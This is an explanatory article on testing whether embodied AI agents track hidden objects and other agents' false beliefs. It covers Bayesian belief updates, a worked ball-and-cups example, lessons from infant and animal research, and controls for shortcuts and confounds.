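# Testing whether embodied agents track hidden state and other agents' beliefs

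## What it means to track hidden state and another's belief

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a warehouse robot or a simulated figure that walks around a 3D house. Such an agent never has all of its surroundings in view. Walls, closed drawers and its own arm block the camera, and things change in rooms it has left. Engineers call this partial observability. To cope with it, an agent has to estimate what it cannot currently see and revise that estimate as events unfold. If people or other machines share the space, it may also need to estimate what they have and have not noticed. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a current example of such a setting, with 300 tasks in a simulated household where each agent sees only part of the house, holds private information and can send only limited messages.

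An agent can do well on many everyday tasks without estimating hidden state or another agent's beliefs, so good performance on them does not show that it keeps such estimates. Psychologists had the same problem with infants and animals, who cannot explain what they know, and evaluators now test artificial agents with methods derived largely from the ones those psychologists developed.

### A ball, three cups and a visitor

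A robot stands at a table with three identical, opaque cups at places A, B and C. A second agent, the visitor, stands beside it. Both watch someone put a ball under the cup at A, and then the visitor leaves the room. Something blocks the robot's camera for a few seconds, during which someone may swap the cups at A and B, moving the ball along with its cup. From past experience, the robot puts the probability of a swap at 0.3. When the view clears, the table looks exactly as before. The robot tilts the cup at A for a quick peek and sees no ball. The visitor then comes back.

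The ball is in one place, and the visitor will look for it in another. A tester wants to know whether the robot can work out both locations.

The cups are identical so that the robot has to track the ball's hidden position. If the cup hiding the ball had a chipped rim, the robot could find the ball by looking for the chip after the shuffle. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found this fault in an existing video benchmark that includes filmed cup games. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model that accepts video, scored 80% on the full set of cup clips. Liu and Lee then removed clips with distinctive or transparent cups and clips without shuffling, and kept only games with three cups. The score fell to 31%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

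### Hidden state, history and belief

The hidden state consists of the facts about the world that matter to the task but that the agent cannot currently observe. Here, the only such fact is the ball's location. The robot does have a history, meaning all its observations so far and the actions it took between them. A history is awkward to act on because it grows with every step, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. A belief state condenses the history into a probability distribution over the possible world states, given what the robot has observed and done. For the robot, this is three probabilities, one for each place the ball could be, which add up to 1.

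The usual mathematical setting for all this is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into AI planning. It describes an agent that acts, receives an observation that reveals the state only in part, and acts again. After each step the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

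b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a possible state of the world before the step, and s′ a possible state after it.
- a is the action the agent took, and o is what it then observed.
- b(s) is the probability the agent gave to s before the step, and b′(s′) is the probability it should give to s′ now.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world passes from s to s′ when the agent does a. Changes that other people cause, such as the swap, enter here too.
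- Σₛ adds up the contributions of all the earlier states from which the world could have reached s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o if the world is now in s′. It expresses how good the sensors are.
- Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of that observation given the old belief. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The full process also includes a reward function, which the agent needs for choosing actions but not for revising its belief.

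*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) splits the update into two operations, which can be illustrated with the cups. The first uses T alone to carry the belief forward through whatever may have happened. Before the camera goes dark, the robot's belief is 1 for A and 0 for the other places. The possible swap shifts 0.3 to B, leaving 0.7 for A. The second operation corrects this forecast with an observation. Suppose that when the ball is at A, a peek there detects it 90% of the time, and that the camera never reports a ball that is not there. Then an empty peek has probability 0.1 if the ball is at A and 1 if it is anywhere else.

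| Place of the ball | Before the blocked view | After the possible swap | Chance of an empty peek under A | Product | After the empty peek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.37, and dividing each by 0.37 gives the last column. The robot has never seen the ball at B or seen anything move, yet B is now more than four times as probable as A because the robot looked and found nothing. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar case with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is a recognisable goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three, and its moves succeed 90% of the time. If it tries to move east twice and never sees the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

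The robot stores probabilities rather than just the most likely place because the best action can depend on how sure it is. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a standard puzzle in which one door hides a prize worth 10, another hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100, and listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1. If the agent has one move left and is 70% confident that a door hides the prize, opening it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on average, so the agent does better to listen. At 95% confidence, opening the door is worth +4.5 on average, so the agent should open it, even though the most likely door is the same in both cases. Similarly, a robot that recorded only "A" after the blocked view would have had no reason to peek.

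Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once a belief state has been computed correctly, no further detail of the history would improve the estimate of the current state. But computing it correctly requires the right T and O, and the exact calculation is generally infeasible in large or continuous worlds, so we shouldn't expect a working robot to run this formula. A tester can still use it as a standard for what a good estimate would be at each moment, and judge how closely the robot's behavior matches that standard.

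### Remembering, updating and attributing

Three different abilities could lie behind a robot's success with the cups, and from outside they are easy to confuse.

The simplest ability is remembering where the ball was last seen. This is enough for object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing, in a definite place, while it is out of view. A robot with only this ability would still assign probability 1 to A after the blocked view. It will never be wrong as long as nobody moves the cups, so a test in which nothing moves cannot show that it can do anything more.

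Updating an unseen location, which is state-tracking proper, requires more than remembering it, because the estimate has to change while the ball stays out of sight. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) explains this requirement with the shell game, in which the player must follow the target cup through the whole video because no single frame or handful of frames contains the answer. Liu and Lee compared remembering with updating by varying the number of swaps in computer-generated videos. Most models were nearly perfect with no swaps, but their scores dropped sharply with one swap and soon fell to chance with more. The cups in these videos moved in plain view, which makes the task easier than the robot's, where the swap itself is out of sight.

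Two Gemini models were an exception at zero swaps. They often identified the right cup but then described swaps that had not taken place, which led them to a wrong answer. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of at the end, accuracy returned to nearly perfect. So a model can score low on an object-permanence test for reasons other than forgetting the object.

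Those results date from March 2026 and no longer describe the best models. *Ask About the Right Moment* (October 2026) reports a test of GPT-6.1 on 56 new videos of the card version of the game, in which the player follows one face-down card through a shuffle. The videos came from Liu and Lee's own generator and had never been public, so they could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-6.1 answered all 56 correctly. This is strong evidence that a current model can keep track of an object's hidden identity while watching the object move, but weaker evidence about embodied agents, because the model watched a finished video and did not control a body or choose where to look.

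Attributing a belief to someone else is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the term in a study of chimpanzees, called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. To predict what the visitor will do, the robot has to work out what the visitor believes from what the visitor saw. *UserHarness* (2026), a method for helping AI agents follow what their users believe, uses the rule that a change updates a person's belief only when that person observes it. The visitor saw the ball go under A and missed everything afterwards, so the robot should treat the visitor as certain that the ball is under A, however much its own estimate has changed.

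This assumes that the visitor has no reason to suspect a swap. A visitor who knew that people swap these cups three times in ten would reason as the robot did and arrive at 0.7 and 0.3, but would still not know about the peek. In both cases the visitor's belief depends on the visitor's history, so the robot should not infer it from its own.

Only attribution requires the robot to keep two separate estimates. Remembering and updating both concern only the ball's location, so each new estimate can overwrite the last. Once the robot has 0.7 and 0.3, it no longer needs its earlier certainty to find the ball, but the visitor still holds that earlier belief. A robot with only one estimate will use 0.19 and 0.81 for the visitor as well, and will wrongly expect the visitor to reach for B.

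Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make this separation formal. An ordinary partially observable process treats other agents only as a kind of noise in T. Their extension, the interactive process, redefines a state as a pair consisting of a physical state of the world and a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs. After the peek, two pairs are possible. With probability 0.19 the ball is at A and the visitor believes it is at A, and with probability 0.81 the ball is at B and the visitor believes it is at A. The robot should thus be 81% confident that the visitor is mistaken and nearly certain that the visitor will reach for A. However, beliefs can nest without limit, as when the visitor has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and in general an agent can compute only approximate updates.

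In a false-belief test, the tester arranges for another agent's belief to differ from the facts, so that predicting from the facts gives the wrong answer. Before the peek, the robot's own estimate favors A, which is also where the visitor will look, so a robot that ignored the visitor would still predict correctly. After the peek, the robot's estimate no longer matches where the visitor will look, so its answer is evidence of whether it tracks the visitor's belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, credit this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, who pointed out in 1978 that one can often predict where somebody will search for an object just by knowing where it is.

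Bloom and German nevertheless object to treating the false-belief test as the measure of theory of mind. To pass, someone has to follow a story, remember both the old and new locations of an object, and resist answering with its actual location. Three-year-olds fail the standard version, but they also fail a version that involves no beliefs, in which a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both versions require keeping two states of the world apart, so this difficulty is not specific to reasoning about minds. Someone may fail the test only because that is too hard, though Bloom and German do regard a success as informative.

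### Where the tests came from

Tests of hidden objects go back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who covered a toy in front of an infant and watched whether the infant searched for it. By Piaget's account, infants of eight to twelve months can retrieve a toy they saw someone hide, but if the toy then goes to a second hiding place, they tend to search at the first. Children can't follow a displacement they have not seen until eighteen to twenty-four months. In one test of this, an adult puts a toy in a matchbox, puts the matchbox under a pillow and slips the toy out there unnoticed. The child passes by looking under the pillow after getting the empty matchbox back. In the terms used above, remembering develops before updating. Other psychologists have since disputed Piaget's ages, because infants of about three and a half months already look longer at events that would be impossible if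 hidden objects persisted, which suggests that infants may register where an object is well before they can organise a search for it.

The tests of belief began with Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged other possible explanations, such as that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done herself.

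One of their later tasks resembles the ball and cups. An actress watches a trainer put an apple under one of three containers, and Sarah chooses between photographs of the actress pointing to the right container and to a wrong one. Because the actress's belief is true, Sarah can choose correctly by knowing where the apple is, without thinking about the actress.

In the same year, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a repair in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (Bennett, 1978). He proposed letting the chimpanzee see something change while the other party is not looking. He also wanted to replace the choice of photographs with situations in which the chimpanzee's own best move depends on what the other will do, so that she would reveal her prediction by how she pursued her own goals. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea of an unseen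 change into a test for children. Thirty years after the original question about chimpanzees, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that they understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. Later experiments with apes have reopened the question of false beliefs.

### Three kinds of evidence

A tester can watch what the agent does. After the empty peek, a robot that has updated its estimate should reach for B, and one that has only remembered should try A again. The peek itself suggests that the agent was uncertain, since it would gain nothing by looking if it already knew. But actions also depend on goals, so, as Bennett put it, an animal's behaviour shows what it thinks only on some assumption about what it wants. A robot that reaches for A may have the wrong estimate, or it may be putting the empty cup away.

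The tester can also measure what surprises the agent. With infants, the usual measure is looking time. With an artificial agent, it can be the probability the agent gave an observation before it arrived, Pr(o | a, b) in the update. A robot that allowed for the swap gave an empty peek a probability of 0.37, while one that was still certain the ball was at A gave it only 0.10. Surprise, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, was 1.4 bits for the first robot and 3.3 bits for the second. A tester could therefore tell the robots apart before either reached for a cup.

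Researchers can also examine an artificial agent's internals. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* that researchers can objectively quantify such an agent's belief states and know precisely what it perceived, which nobody can do with an animal. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. There is reason to expect a probe to find information about beliefs, since Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that networks with a memory came to encode information about the belief state as they learned to act. In the robot's case, a tester would look for 0.19 and 0.81, and separately for the visitor's certainty about A. Recovering both would show that the network contains the information, but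 a behavioural test would still be needed to show whether the robot uses it to predict the visitor.

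## Stating the claim and the explanations it must beat

Suppose the robot finds nothing under A and then reaches for B. A tester could conclude that the robot passes this task, that it keeps an estimate of hidden objects, or that it works out where they are the way people do. These conclusions need different evidence, so the tester should choose one and write it down before the first trial.

The claim that a robot passes a task describes its score. Testers need enough trials to rule out luck, and the claim holds only for the cups, lighting and timing in the test. The claim that the robot keeps an estimate of hidden objects explains why the score is high, and it implies that the robot will also succeed with other objects and hiding places. To support it, testers need trials in which a robot without such an estimate would act differently. The claim that the robot computes this estimate as humans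 do requires data from people on the same task, including their mistakes, and usually evidence from inside the robot's network.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind to a confusion between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it. In their example, a lookup table of products gets more multiplication problems right each time its owner adds a missing pair of numbers, although it never multiplies anything. They also imagine an engineer who programs a robot to pass the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. The robot raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects red. It passes, but nobody should conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test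 is worthless for children.

Hu and colleagues want evaluators to test claims about a system's computation. For an embodied agent, though, the claim that it keeps an estimate is usually more useful. A warehouse robot that explicitly ran the Bayesian update would keep an estimate of hidden objects, even if it bore little resemblance to an infant.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the tester wants to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

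One check of construct validity is whether a test's scores correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for supposedly different abilities correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability, so a test's name is weak evidence of what it measures. If scores on a hidden-object test rise and fall with scores on grasping visible objects, the test may mostly measure grasping.

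A tester can also list the other ways an agent could have achieved its score and try to exclude each one. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, do this for claims that an AI agent is anxious or helpless. They pair each rival explanation with a test that would exclude it, then record whether a study excluded it, left it untested or found evidence for it. The same method works for claims that an agent tracks hidden state.

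### Other ways to pass

The simplest rival explanation is that the agent goes to the last place it saw the object. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), one team invented 30 agents and generated their results on a battery of object-permanence tasks in a simulated 3D arena, and a second team tried to infer each agent's abilities from those results. Two "fraudster" agents always went to where the reward was last visible. They succeeded on 99% and 94% of tasks, and the second team could not tell them from agents with object permanence.

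The fraudsters' rule fails on one type of task, adapted from experiments with day-old chicks. A reward rolls away, the agent's view goes dark, and the reward turns aside behind a screen before the view returns. An agent that heads for the last-seen place falls into lava. But the battery had only 36 of these tasks, compared with 359 three-cup tasks, so failing them barely lowered the average. Testers can control for the rule by moving the object while it is out of view and reporting those trials separately. They can also run a hand-coded agent that follows the suspected rule. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) supplies hand-coded agents, along with random agents for measuring chance. If the rule-following agent passes, the robot's passing does not show that it tracks anything.

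The agent may instead follow a visible cue, such as the hand that hid the object. This problem is common in the animal research. Wrape and Hammonds (2019) report a review by the psychologist Jaakkola, who concluded that only one of 40 studies clearly showed, with proper controls, an animal following an object's unseen movement. Other researchers dispute this conclusion. In *Horses’ (Equus caballus) Ability to Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks*, the experimenter took useful precautions by touching both sides of the board, covering both at once with identical cups, changing hands halfway through the crossing, and randomising the reward's side and the direction of the crossing. The person presenting the cups to a robot should also not know where the ball is.

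Training on the test is harder to exclude. A language model's training text may have included the test items, a problem known as data contamination. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark built partly from older theory-of-mind stories, checks for this by asking the model to produce an example from a named benchmark, and by giving it the first sentence of a story and asking for the next. Neither check flagged the sampled stories, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and *MuSeToM* does not rule contamination out. Hu and colleagues add that if a model is available only through an online service, its developer can keep updating it on the items it failed. They recommend testing frozen models, ideally open ones.

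Robots can memorise a layout similarly. A vision-language-action model is a robot control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of them on simulated tabletop tasks after swapping the requested object with another, with everything in plain view. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, and the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. When Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but requested a different object, three models went to the place required by the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. The other three usually went to the newly requested object's training position. A tester therefore needs to make both changes, each separately, because either one alone can leave a memorised habit undetected.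 The test also depends on how far the objects move. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the success of two such models fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units.

In any simulator, rendering artefacts could explain an agent's success. The ball may cast a faint shadow past the rim of its cup, or the occupied cup may sit one pixel higher than the others. To check, a tester can train a small image classifier to find the ball from single frames recorded after the swap. If it does better than chance, which is one in three, on new frames, the images contain a clue. The blackout itself is easier to keep free of clues. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) replaces the agent's camera image with a black one, which leaves no trace of the scene.

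Finally, the agent may read the answer from a log or from notes. Whether this undermines the claim depends on who wrote the record. If the robot wrote "ball under A" from its own observations and revised the entry after the peek, the notes are part of how the whole system keeps its estimate. If the simulator wrote the ball's true position into a file the robot can read, the robot has not tracked the ball. The control is to remove the simulator's log and run the test both with the robot's notes available and with them erased. Schulz and Scheuber use a similar control, a new conversation with no text carried over, which they call a fresh start.

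### Other ways to fail

Auxiliary task demands are everything a task requires besides the ability under test. In the cups task, the robot also has to see the cups, understand the instruction, move its arm accurately and have a reason to find the ball.

Poor vision can affect an agent only under specific conditions. One of the 30 invented agents failed 90% of the time whenever a screen in front of the reward was bright green, and the second team mistook this for a slight weakness with lava. Poor motor control is easier to spot if the tester watches the arm as well as the final result. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), an arm missed its grasp of a sponge by less than a centimetre. If a tester counted only completed grasps, it would score the same zero as an arm that went to the wrong end of the table. Zhang and colleagues avoid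 this by scoring where the gripper first closes.

As for misread instructions, *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut π0.5's success on two-armed tasks by 63.6% relative to the original wording. Another model, ACT, lost less than 1%, but probably because its actions don't depend on the instructions at all. Stable scores across rewordings therefore don't prove understanding, and the tester should also check that changing an instruction's meaning changes the action.

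A hungry chimpanzee will look for food, but an artificial agent needs its training or instructions to give it a reason to look for a ball. The object-permanence battery therefore includes tasks that test whether agents approach rewards at all. It also includes 239 versions of the cup task with the reward in view. An agent that fails these tasks has some problem other than tracking hidden objects.

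### Why a pass and a failure differ in strength

To reach the right cup, the robot needs all of these abilities. If it sees the scene correctly 90% of the time, understands the instruction 90% of the time and grasps accurately 80% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will succeed in only about 65% of trials even with perfect tracking. A failure shows that at least one ability failed, while a pass shows that they all worked, provided that no rival explanation accounts for it.

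Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 could already locate a moved object and use that information, but usually went to the memorised place instead. By a stricter count, it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This fell to 0 when they blocked the route by which the instruction influenced the arm through the image, and rose to 64 when they instead blocked the instruction's direct route to the arm.

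Failure on a hidden-ball test is much more informative when the same robot passes a matched version with the ball in view. Problems with seeing, understanding, grasping or motivation are then unlikely to explain the failure, which leaves difficulty tracking something hidden as the remaining explanation. If the robot fails both versions, the results don't show whether it can track hidden objects.

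Passing a test is strong evidence of tracking only if the test rules out other explanations for the agent's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, philosophers have largely rejected the idea that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour should be accepted by default, an issue that "False-belief tests without words" revisits with apes. A tester should therefore run a trial in which relying on the last-seen place gives the wrong answer, rather than assume that the robot uses this rule because it is simple. How strict the tester should be also depends on the consequences of a mistake. For a robot that will work among people, wrongly concluding that it can track is usually worse than wrongly concluding that it can't.

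### Reusing tests made for people

The best-known false-belief test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a toy on the bed and leaves, Anne hides it under the bed, and the child says where Sally will look for it. *All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), an April Fool's paper, announced an AI model, "ToM and GeRRI", that performed on this task about as well as three-year-olds, who usually fail it. It seriously argues that false-belief tasks cover a narrow part of theory of mind, that psychologists designed them to study human development, and that a model that is good at recognising patterns can score well without any understanding that generalises.

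*Position* (2025) makes a statistical argument against giving human tests to AI. Before comparing scores between two populations, a researcher has to show measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both. Without this, "the robot scored like a four-year-old" has no clear meaning. The human side of such comparisons is also less reliable than it looks. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave items from nine benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers agreed with the official labels only 69.7% of the time.

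There is also evidence that models have learned the familiar items. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) points out that small changes to the Sally-Anne story often confuse language models, and attributes this to contamination. However, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering handle such changes better. Changing an item can also add new difficulties. In one altered story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but is transparent, so answering correctly also requires realizing that anyone can see what is inside. Language models often missed this, but Hu and colleagues note that people also did worse on such versions, though not as badly as the models.

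None of this counts against the design of the Sally-Anne task, whose logic does not depend on the test-taker being a child. It makes sense to keep the design and change the items, as *Language Models Might Not Understand You* does by generating new stories from a controlled sequence of events. Changing only the names is probably not enough, since *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that a minor variation on a known task may count as contamination. The object's possible locations should also be equally plausible. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen, a model may predict that she will look there simply because forks belong in kitchens.

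Hu and colleagues note that a written story makes every detail seem relevant, because readers assume the writer had a reason to include it. Researchers can avoid this problem with an embodied agent by acting the scene out in front of it. This is also close to the original test, which used dolls.

### A specification for the ball and cups

If a robot peeks under A, finds it empty and then reaches for B, it may just be avoiding A and guessing between the other two cups. So the scene from the previous section needs another step, in which a person rests a hand on each of two cups before the camera goes dark. The robot has learned in practice that this person swaps the touched cups three times in ten and never moves the third.

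Suppose the robot peeks under the cup where it last saw the ball and finds nothing. If the person touched that cup and one other, the robot should choose the other touched cup, which holds the ball with probability 0.81. If the person touched only the other two cups, the ball cannot have moved, so the peek must have missed it and the robot should try the same cup again. A robot that always returns to where it last saw the ball fails in the first case, and one that avoids cups it found empty or follows the person's hands fails in the second.

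| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot keeps and revises an estimate of where the unseen ball is, and keeps a separate estimate of where the visitor thinks it is. |
| Not claimed | That it does either as a person does. |
| Ball trials | 40 in which the person touches the ball's cup, and 40 in which the person touches the other two. Every peek comes up empty. |
| Visitor trials | The person always touches the ball's cup. The robot slides a plate to the cup it expects the visitor to choose. In 40 trials the visitor was away during the blackout (right answer: the starting cup). In 40 the visitor stayed and watched (right answer: the other touched cup). |
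| Scoring | Where the gripper first closes, or where the plate goes. The right answer is the most probable cup given the evidence, even if the ball is elsewhere. |
| Pass mark | 30 of 40 in each set. Random choice between two cups gets this far about once in 900 attempts. |
| Last-seen place | Compare the two sets of ball trials. Run a hand-coded agent that follows this rule. |
| Visible cues | Use identical cups, randomise positions and touched pairs, and keep the presenter ignorant of the ball's place. |
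| Training on the test | Freeze the model. Add unfamiliar rooms, four cups and two blackouts in a row. |
| Rendering artefacts | Black out the camera completely. Check that a classifier cannot find the ball from single later frames. |
| Logs and notes | Remove the simulator's log. Run with the robot's own notes available and erased. |
| Vision, movement and motivation | Repeat with transparent cups and the same reward. Require 36 of 40. |
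| Misread instruction | With transparent cups, reword the instruction, then ask for an empty cup instead. |
| If it passes every set and control | The claim holds for scenes like these. A learned behaviour rule could still explain the visitor trials. |
| If it passes only the ball trials | It tracks the ball, but there is no evidence that it tracks the visitor's belief. |
| If it fails the ball trials but passes with transparent cups | It probably does not track the ball under these conditions. |
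| If it fails with transparent cups | No conclusion about tracking. Fix the task or the robot and start again. |

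## Tests that ask an agent to find a hidden object

In a search test, such as the ball trials above, the evaluator hides something the subject wants and scores where the subject looks for it. Search tests are a sensible place to start because psychologists have given them to infants and animals for about a century and have learned a lot about why subjects pass or fail them for the wrong reasons.

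### From simple hiding to unseen moves

Piaget divided the development of object permanence into six stages. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* describes three search tests of increasing difficulty that correspond to the last three stages. In the easiest, the experimenter hides an object in one place while the subject watches. In the next, the experimenter moves the object to several hiding places in turn, and the subject sees each move. In the hardest, called invisible displacement, the object travels from one hiding place to another inside a container or behind a barrier. *Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys, gives 12 to 18 months as the age at which children pass the middle test, between the ages Piaget gave for the other two.

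The robot's cups can be used for all three tests. If nobody touches the cups after the ball goes under A, the test is simple hiding. If someone moves the ball from cup to cup in front of the camera, the test is visible displacement. If the swap happens during the blackout, it is invisible displacement. According to *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance*, the hardest test requires a child to keep the object in mind, follow its movement while it is invisible, and infer from an empty container where it must be. The robot has to make the same kind of inference after it looks under a cup and finds nothing.

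*Development of cognition in corvids* reports that young animals of many species also succeed with partly hidden objects first, then with fully hidden ones and later with displaced ones. But the age at which a subject succeeds depends heavily on what it has to do. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised without ever seeing one object pass behind another. They imprinted on a virtual object and then tried to rejoin it after it went behind a screen. In a test that included invisible displacements, they spent more time near the correct screen throughout a two-minute search. The chicks only had to walk towards something they were attached to, whereas Piaget's infants had to plan a reach and uncover a toy.

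Artificial agents need not follow this order, since a developer can train an agent on the hardest test alone. An evaluator therefore still needs to run the easy tests even if the agent has passed a hard one.

### What the A-not-B error shows

The A-not-B task adds a second hiding place to simple hiding. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes the usual procedure. The infant faces a box with two lidded troughs and watches the experimenter hide a toy in trough A. After a short delay the experimenter pushes the box within reach, and the infant retrieves the toy. They repeat this six times. Then the experimenter hides the toy in trough B, again while the infant watches. Infants of about 7 to 10 months typically reach for A.

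Piaget took this error as a sign that the infant's grasp of object permanence was still fragile. But the error depends on the delay between hiding and searching. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* recounts how the psychologist Adele Diamond varied this delay and found that infants who had been making the error stopped when it fell to two or three seconds. An infant who knows that hidden objects persist should still know it after five seconds. Diamond proposed instead that the infant has to remember the new location through the delay and suppress a well-practised reach to the old one.

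Memory can't be the whole explanation either. Infants make the error even when the toy sits uncovered at B, as Dunn and Bremner (2019) point out in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* also cites experiments in which infants made the error with no hidden object, and others in which two-year-olds did. It attributes the error to the way a practised reach influences the next one. An infant with this habit could make the error while knowing where the toy is.

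The experimenter may also be misleading the infant. In a 2008 experiment by Topál and colleagues, 81% of infants made the error when the adult smiled, made eye contact and talked to them. This fell to 48% when the adult sat facing away, and to 41% when a curtain hid the adult. Topál and colleagues concluded that infants had taken the friendly signals as a lesson that toys belong at A. Dunn and Bremner object that the infants may instead have been distracted by the odd situation and searched at random, which would also produce an error rate near 50% with two hiding places. They tested 48 nine-month-olds with the experimenter always in view, changing only the direction of the experimenter's gaze. Few infants searched wrongly when the experimenter looked towards B, and infants made longer runs of errors when the experimenter looked towards A. The infants' glances at the experimenter suggested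 that they expected to find the toy where they had searched, which counts against the idea that they knew it was at B but couldn't stop themselves from reaching to A. Dunn and Bremner doubt that the task can tell us much about how object permanence develops, whichever account is right.

Many psychologists now use the A-not-B task to measure executive functioning, which includes working memory and the ability to suppress a habitual response. In *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026) reviewed 53 papers that used the task to assess executive functioning or closely related abilities. They note that longer delays produce more errors and that adding hiding places often reduces the tendency to return to A.

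So the error shows that an infant's past reaches, or an adult's signals, can outweigh what the infant has just seen. It does not show that the infant thinks the toy no longer exists. A younger infant's failure to search at all does not show this either, given the looking-time results discussed in "Tests that measure surprise at impossible events".

The vision-language-action models that reached for an object's position in training, although the object was visible somewhere else, made much the same error as infants who reach for A when the toy lies uncovered at B. If a robot fails an A-not-B test, the evaluator should repeat the B trial with the cover off. A robot that still goes to A has a problem with habit, whether or not it can track hidden objects. Varying the number of A trials also helps identify the source of the habit, because a habit formed during the test should grow stronger with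 repetition, while one left over from training may appear on the first trial.

### The Animal-AI laboratory

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D laboratory in which an artificial agent can take the place of the animal. *The Animal-AI Environment* describes a square arena, 40 units across, where the experimenter places walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The agent is one unit wide and has a first-person view. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees left or right, combine a move with a turn, or do nothing. The episode ends with a reward if the agent touches a green sphere, the usual goal. It also ends if the agent touches a red "death zone", the lava of the earlier examples, but the agent then loses reward. The agent also loses a little reward at every step. This replaces the hunger that makes a laboratory animal hurry.

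The most useful feature for hidden-object tests is that the experimenter can freeze the agent at the start while everything else keeps moving, so it must watch the hiding before it can act. The experimenter can also turn the lights out for a chosen period. People can play the same tasks from the same first-person view, using a keyboard or hand-held controller, which allows direct comparisons between children and artificial agents.

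The battery of object-permanence tasks mentioned in the previous section comes from O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites). *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* reports that the full collection has more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and more than 250,000 basic tasks that do not. With this many tasks, evaluators can test other explanations for an agent's success, such as that previous rewards taught it to go forward a certain distance and turn left. The section "Combining several tests into one judgement" covers the statistical modelling of these scores.

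### Cups, holes and blackouts

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three types of task from O-PIAAGETS. Each has a control version with the same layout where the goal stays visible.

The three-cup task comes from a set of tests for primates. The agent watches a goal fall into one of three walled areas, the "cups", where the walls hide it. The agent then has to choose which of three ramps to climb. Each ramp lets the agent into a cup but not out again, so it can't search the cups one after another. In the control version the walls are transparent or missing.

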